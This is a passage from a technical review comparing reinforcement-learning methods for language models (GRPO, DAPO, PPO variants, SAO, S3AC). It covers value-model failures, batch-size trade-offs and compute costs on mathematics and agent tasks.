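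### Beyond Qwen and mathematics

DAPO's experiment, *Part I* and Lian's comparison all used Qwen models. This is a reason for caution, because one Qwen model improved even with random rewards, and its earlier training data may have included test problems.

Earlier exposure to the test problems is unlikely to explain DAPO's whole result. Every run in its table started from the same model, which scored close to 0% on AIME 2024 before training. If the model had seen the problems, all six runs would have had the same advantage. Some techniques might still be better than others at bringing out memorized solutions, and a test on newer problems would have ruled this out.

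The Llama-4 Scout run is the best evidence here that a recipe with some of DAPO's parts works in another model family. ScaleRL trained Scout without signs of instability, and fewer than 2% of its answers hit the length limit. The precision fix helped Scout more than it had helped the smaller model in the finished recipe. However, GSPO repeatedly diverged on Scout, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help. GSPO had worked well for the Qwen team on its own mixture-of-experts models, and the ScaleRL team found no bug that would explain the different result.

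The same study trained one model on mathematics and code together. Accuracy on both followed smooth curves, with projected final levels of 0.595 and 0.615. This shows that a model can learn from code with the recipe. But the study did not compare GRPO, DAPO and ScaleRL on code or on Scout, so these runs don't show whether DAPO's advantage over GRPO carries over to either.

Early entropy collapse also occurs outside Qwen models and mathematics, as it did with the Gemma model in *ReToolSQL*. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

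DAPO was not designed to handle slow evaluation, which is a difficulty with tasks that take many steps in a real environment. Guo and colleagues made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks. Dynamic sampling makes the delay worse because it requires extra attempts and then discards many of them.

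### Which parts are still in use

Projects published in 2026 rarely use GRPO or DAPO in their original form. Most keep the comparison within a group and change other parts of the method.

| Component | Kept by | Changed by |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean as the baseline | *CUA-Gym*, *TRiMS* | – |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | – | *CUA-Gym* (no division), *TRiMS* (whole batch) |
| Averaging over all of a group's tokens | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | *Falcon Perception-HD* (division by a constant) |
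| Clipping each token's ratio | *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, with IcePop's mask added | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (CISPO), *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (GSPO) |
| Refilling the batch with mixed groups | *S3AC*, with a value model to choose prompts | – |
| Masking every truncated answer | – | *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (only promising ones) |
| No KL penalty | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | *ReToolSQL* (a penalty early in training) |

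Clipping has changed the most, largely because token ratios are least reliable in mixture-of-experts models. DAPO's bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 are still a common baseline, but developers of large models increasingly cap the weights or clip whole responses instead. Dynamic sampling is now used mainly in a form that takes less compute, in which the trainer drops groups whose responses all get the same reward and often predicts which groups these will be.

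A method's name can hide these changes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since then, describes ScaleRL as built on GRPO. ScaleRL does subtract the group mean, but it uses a different divisor, averages differently and does not use GRPO's form of clipping. A report that a model "uses GRPO" may therefore mean little more than that its training compares several answers to the same prompt and has no value model.

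## When a learned value model does better

Most of these recipes leave out the value model because early attempts to train one on long answers failed. Since 2025, several teams have found specific causes of these failures and fixed many of them. With these fixes, value models now beat group averages in some settings, mainly when each update uses few responses or a task takes many steps.

### Why value models failed on long answers

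In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO. Its answers quickly became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems fell. The checker did not reward brevity, so the advantages must have caused the problem.

The team traced the problem to starting the value model as a copy of a reward model, a habit from reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. As a value model, it predicts a higher reward as the response grows, even if the reasoning isn't improving. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) credits each rise to the latest token and, with smaller weights, to earlier ones. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights add up to 20, so a steady rise of 0.001 per token gives every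 token far from the end an advantage of 0.02, whether the answer is right or wrong. Early tokens get more of this false credit than late ones, which the team says is why the policy learned to write shorter responses.

Starting from a copy of the policy also gives poor predictions at first. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, tracked the explained variance of such a value model:

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}.$$

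A score of 1 means the predictions match the targets up to a constant, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. After ten steps of training the value model alone, the score was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on problems that required a Python tool. It took another 20 to 26 steps to reach zero, while the policy was already learning from these predictions.

The second problem is that when $\lambda$ is below 1, the final reward has less effect on the advantages of tokens further from the end of a long response. This also affects the value model. Its usual training target is its own prediction plus the GAE advantage, so for most of a long response it learns from its own predictions.

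The third problem is that the value model's predictions barely change within a response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped responses at intermediate points, sampled several continuations from each, and used the share that were correct to estimate the true chance of success. This estimate often changed sharply between neighboring steps of reasoning, while the value model's prediction stayed nearly level or even moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. A flat value model can still serve as a baseline for the prompt, but it gives every token nearly the same credit, as GRPO does.

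Part of the explanation is in the loss. If the target at every position is the final reward $R$, the loss for one response splits into two parts. With $v_t$ for the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction,

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t).$$

The variance term penalizes differences between the predictions within a response. For a correct response with predictions of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.150. Predicting their average, 0.633, at all three positions would lower it to 0.134. Most partial responses appear only once in training, so the value model has little evidence that one position is better than the next to weigh against this penalty. With unlimited data the penalty would do no harm, because the average squared error is still lowest when each prediction equals the true chance of success.

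Neighboring positions also share nearly all their text, so their gradients are similar and training on all of them repeats almost the same update. The same flattening occurred in FrozenLake, a simulated maze. With the training settings fixed, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Unlocking the Critic*. After reading only 256 tokens, their value model was about 96% accurate at ranking responses that would succeed above ones that would fail. Much of this accuracy came from recognizing which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, accuracy was close to chance at first and reached 84% after 4,096 tokens.

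### Repairs in VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan and colleagues' method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes to PPO. It adds value pretraining, which trains the value model on the final rewards of sampled responses while the policy stays fixed. Reinforcement learning starts only once the value model's predictions are reasonably accurate. VC-PPO also uses separate $\lambda$ values for the two models. The value model learns with $\lambda = 1$, so its target at every position is the actual final reward, while the policy keeps a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

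| Method, context limit of 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. On graduate-level science questions and programming problems, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

Pretraining clearly helps, but the test of separate $\lambda$ settings is harder to interpret. The run without separate settings has the same scores on three of four measures as a VC-PPO run in which the policy also used $\lambda = 1$, so it probably used 1 for both models. If so, the comparison shows that the policy does better with $\lambda$ slightly below 1, but not how much a lower $\lambda$ harms the value model. The lead over GRPO also depends on the baseline, since DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same base model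 without a value model.

*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. For long responses, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. This weight is 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$, so the advantage estimate relies less on the value model's intermediate predictions as $\alpha$ increases.

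VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, ten points above DAPO with the same Qwen2.5 base model, and none of its repeated runs crashed. VAPO also uses DAPO's higher upper clip bound and token-level averaging, samples several responses per prompt, and adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. DAPO doesn't have this loss, so the value model may not account for the whole lead.

Neither method addresses value flattening. Training the value model with $\lambda = 1$ even creates the condition behind the variance penalty, because it gives every position the same target. Li, Yan and colleagues' remedy is to train the value model on only three widely spaced positions per response. This lowered its error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. It also improved the policies they trained from Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

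### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO), looked for the remaining faults by changing a standard PPO recipe one part at a time. They used the small test from the research on numerical precision, in which a sound method should reach nearly 100% on 1,460 solvable problems. The main changes were:

1. **A different clipping rule.** PPO's reward collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$, where errors in the value model don't bias the gradient. Replacing its ratio clipping with DPPO's limit on the absolute change in probability made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again, so they used this setting to test the next changes.
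2. **Bounded predictions.** With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward can't be below 0 or above 1, but an ordinary output layer can predict values far outside that range. They passed the output through an arctangent function that keeps it within the range.
3. **Final rewards as targets.** This is VC-PPO's change for the value model. Without it, explained variance was close to 1 even while training was unstable, because the targets contained the value model's own earlier predictions.
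4. **No normalization of advantages over the batch.** As the policy masters the problems, its advantages should shrink towards zero. Dividing them by their standard deviation scales them back up and amplifies the remaining noise, much as GRPO's division does in a group with nearly equal scores.
5. **A length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$.** This learned faster than $\lambda = 1$ and overfitted less than a fixed 0.99.

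They then trained a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,300 problems. BPCO sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, but both used the same total number of responses and the same policy objective. BPCO reached a higher training reward and higher accuracy on AIME 2025. It also beat an earlier value-model recipe that lacked only the second and fourth changes, which is fairly direct evidence that these two matter. On two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion weights, BPCO matched or beat Dr. GRPO.

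The first change suggests that the value model did not cause every failure. Li, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When they made 2 to 16 updates from each batch, the policy's entropy either collapsed or kept drifting upwards, but with one update per full batch, PPO trained stably for hundreds of steps. In both studies, limiting how far the policy moved removed an instability that others had attributed to the value model.

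### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Each comparison so far used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the number of responses per policy update, $B$, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, with IcePop's mask on extreme ratios, and started from the same policy in each setting. They differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

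In the mathematics runs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model trained on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did computer tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. GRPO used groups of 16 responses, except at the three smallest batch sizes in mathematics, where it used groups of two, four and eight. PPO sampled one response per prompt and used a pretrained value model and a length-adaptive $\lambda$.

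The table gives average test accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and average reward over two terminal benchmarks. Before training, the models scored 20.0% and 18.0%.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
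| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led by 2.7 points with four responses per update and by 1.9 points with 16. At the two largest batch sizes, GRPO tied with the PPO versions that relied lightly on the value model and beat the one that relied on it heavily ($\alpha = 0.1$). In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048 responses per update. PPO with 512 responses did about as well as GRPO with 2,048.

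PPO may do better at small batch sizes partly because each update covers more prompts. With 128 responses per update, PPO covers 128 terminal tasks and GRPO covers eight, and GRPO gets no learning signal from any group whose rewards are all equal. The runs didn't replace those groups as DAPO does. On math tasks, at least, gradient measurements suggest that a different group size would have helped GRPO only slightly.

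The control runs used two simulated machines, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO as episodes got longer. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 attempts per update for the shortest episodes, 256 for the medium ones and 65,536 for the longest. On the longest HalfCheetah episodes, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update.

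DAPO and VAPO both used 512 responses per update, a size at which a value model still had a clear lead in the terminal runs.

### Why larger batches favor GRPO

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely the estimated gradient matches the direction of the true one. They describe each method by its alignment $c$ and its noise scale $\nu$. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient estimate and the true gradient, so it is 1 when the two point the same way. The noise scale is the variance of a single response's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

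Averaging over $B$ responses divides the variance by $B$ but leaves the average direction unchanged. If the average estimate has length $m$, the component of the batch estimate along the true gradient averages $cm$. Noise adds length in other directions, so the squared length of the batch estimate averages $m^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing the first length by the second gives the approximation

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

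When $B$ is small, noise dominates, and the method with the larger $c^2/\nu$ does better. When $B$ is very large, the expected cosine approaches $c$, and more responses can't raise it above $c$.

A value model typically lowers the noise, but bootstrapping from its wrong predictions lowers the alignment $c$. Subtracting the group mean keeps the average direction exact ($c = 1$). GRPO's division by the standard deviation can lower $c$ somewhat because it reweights the prompts.

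As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$.

| Responses per update | PPO, expected cosine | GRPO, expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover. Write $a$ for the squared ratio of the alignments, which is $(0.9/0.6)^2 = 2.25$ here. Then

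$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - a\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{a - 1} = \frac{1{,}000 - 2.25 \times 100}{2.25 - 1} = 620.$$

If PPO relied less on its value model, it might have $c = 0.85$ and $\nu = 400$, which would move the crossover to a batch size of about 4,550. Doubling both methods' noise would double the crossover batch size, which is one way longer tasks can favor a value model.

The team checked this account in the control tasks, using about two million simulated attempts to estimate the true gradient precisely. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO and had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

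The link to language models is less direct because their training reuses older responses and AdamW changes the direction of each update. The two language-model tasks also differ in much more than length, so the later tie in terminal tasks can't be attributed to length alone.

The accuracy results come from two small language models, and each terminal setting had only one training run, so its reported error range covers repeated tests of one trained model. The value models also received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. Removing this information in mathematics changed average test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The team didn't run that check on terminal tasks, where the hidden information may matter more.

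### GPU time and memory

Training a value model takes extra GPU time per response, but it can reduce the number of responses needed. In the terminal runs, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 responses per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run needed 91 GPU hours and the GRPO run 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU hours for pretraining the value model, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Even with all of that time included, the PPO run would use less than half the GPU hours of the GRPO run.

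At 2,048 responses per update, the scores tied and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less GPU time than PPO. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch. The value model is therefore worth using when the compute budget is small, or when each attempt takes a lot of time or other resources. The compute estimates exclude the processor time of the sandboxes in which the terminal agents ran their commands. That time grows with the number of attempts, so including it would favor PPO's smaller batches.

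PPO needs memory for a value model however small the batches are, so a team with barely enough memory for the policy may have to use GRPO even where PPO would take fewer GPU hours.

### One response per prompt for agents

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAO, a method for agents that use tools over many turns. Some attempts at a task take far longer than others. GRPO can't use any response in a group until the slowest one finishes, so the early ones go stale. SAO samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is ready.

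SAO has no group to average over, so it depends heavily on its value model. It pretrains the value model on a large set of responses and then updates it twice for every policy update. It freezes the value model's attention layers because their gradients were unstable. An agent's transcript contains text that the agent didn't write, such as the output of a program. SAO's version of GAE skips this text and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next. To limit the effect of stale data, SAO drops every token whose probability ratio falls outside fixed limits, as IcePop does.

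The team trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights to solve mathematics problems with Python. Each update used 128 responses, which for GRPO meant eight responses to each of 16 prompts.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, last score before it collapsed | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| One response per prompt, recent average reward as the baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |
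| SAO with one value update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO without frozen attention | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |

The mask made the larger difference, raising GRPO's score on AIME 2025 by 9.3 points. SAO scored another 3.8 points higher, but its lead appeared only after about 400 steps. Replacing the value model with the average of each prompt's recent rewards did much worse, so single-response training needed a good value model here.

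On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the mask scored 27.0%. The test has 500 tasks, so with one attempt per task, this gap could easily be chance. SAO was also used in a much larger project, training the 750-billion-weight model GLM-5.2, but without a comparison with GRPO.

Groups are also impractical when an agent learns from live use, because a user's request usually produces only one attempt. Hou and colleagues simulated live use with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training. The policy recovered faster after each change when a value model provided the baseline than when the baseline was an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

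### Value models with and without groups

*S3AC* tests value models with and without groups on reasoning models with 1.5 to 397 billion weights. It pretrains the value model on responses from policies of different strengths, because a value model trained only on the starting policy's responses could learn that long answers are nearly always wrong. Only 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% for a policy late in training.

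The project also found that the value model's new output layer, with only 2,048 weights, accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. As a result, the usual limit on gradient size shrank the updates to the rest of the network. The project therefore starts the output layer with smaller weights and raises the limit from 1 to 10.

The table compares S3AC with the best tested method that doesn't use a value model. With groups of responses, this was a modern version of GRPO with dynamic sampling and CISPO's capped weights. The benchmarks differ between models.

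| Model | Responses per prompt | Best without a value model | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 16 | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 16 | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 8 | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 8 | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 1 | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 1 | 30.4% | 29.8% |
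| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 1 | 70.4% | 80.9% |

Part of S3AC's 4.1-point lead at 35 billion weights came from choosing prompts by predicted difficulty. With prompts drawn uniformly, S3AC scored 79.0%, so prompt selection accounted for about 1.5 points of the lead. The 397-billion-weight run is the cleaner comparison because it used uniformly drawn prompts, and S3AC still led by 2.2 points.

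That run used about 1,024 responses per update, a batch size at which Wei and colleagues found a tie on math tasks. But its responses could be up to 62,000 tokens long, compared with 4,096 in their test. The result fits their finding that harder and longer tasks delay the crossover, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

S3AC's lead with one response per prompt at 35 billion weights is the largest in the table, but its size is uncertain. The table lists a score of 80.9%, while the paper's comparison of prompt-selection methods lists a best score of 76.9% for S3AC with one response per prompt. With the lower score, S3AC would still lead by 6.5 points. Both methods without a value model improved early and then declined, while S3AC kept most of its gains.

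S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per update than GRPO. This is close to PPO's overhead of 22% to 41% on terminal tasks, which follows from Wei and colleagues' estimate that GRPO saves 18% to 29% compared with PPO. The S3AC project didn't systematically test how much results vary between training runs, and it didn't test agents.

### The case for keeping groups

A developer who trains a value model has to choose its pretraining data, learning rate, number of updates, frozen layers and $\lambda$, and mistakes can cancel the benefit. On AIME 2025, for example, SAO without frozen attention scored 2.9 points below GRPO with the same mask, though it still scored higher on BeyondAIME. GRPO needs none of these choices, and its baseline reflects the current success rate from the first update.

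A wrong value model can also push training in a consistent direction. Li, Li and colleagues found that their well-trained value model gave lower scores to longer responses, even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. When they used its raw final score as the reward, the policy stopped producing reasoning. Ordinary PPO is less vulnerable because a checker supplies the reward, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, the value model's errors still enter the advantages. A group average does not introduce this length bias.

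Bai and colleagues tested SAO without its pretrained value model, which is not publicly available. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model for 500 steps with GRPO and with a version of SAO whose value model started as a copy of the policy. On mathematics, GRPO led by 11.1 points at step 200 and by 1.7 at step 500. On problems where the model had a Python tool, GRPO led by 6.0 points at step 100 but trailed by 1.4 at step 500. The final gaps are small, but the early ones are large enough to make GRPO the better choice for a short run without value pretraining.

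Their method, Li²SAO, uses groups to get past this early stage. At first, the policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the value model learns to predict how each response's reward will differ from its group's average. Once the value model predicts these differences well enough, training switches to one response per prompt and computes advantages with GAE. In their experiments, Li²SAO matched or beat GRPO early in training and reached higher accuracy later.
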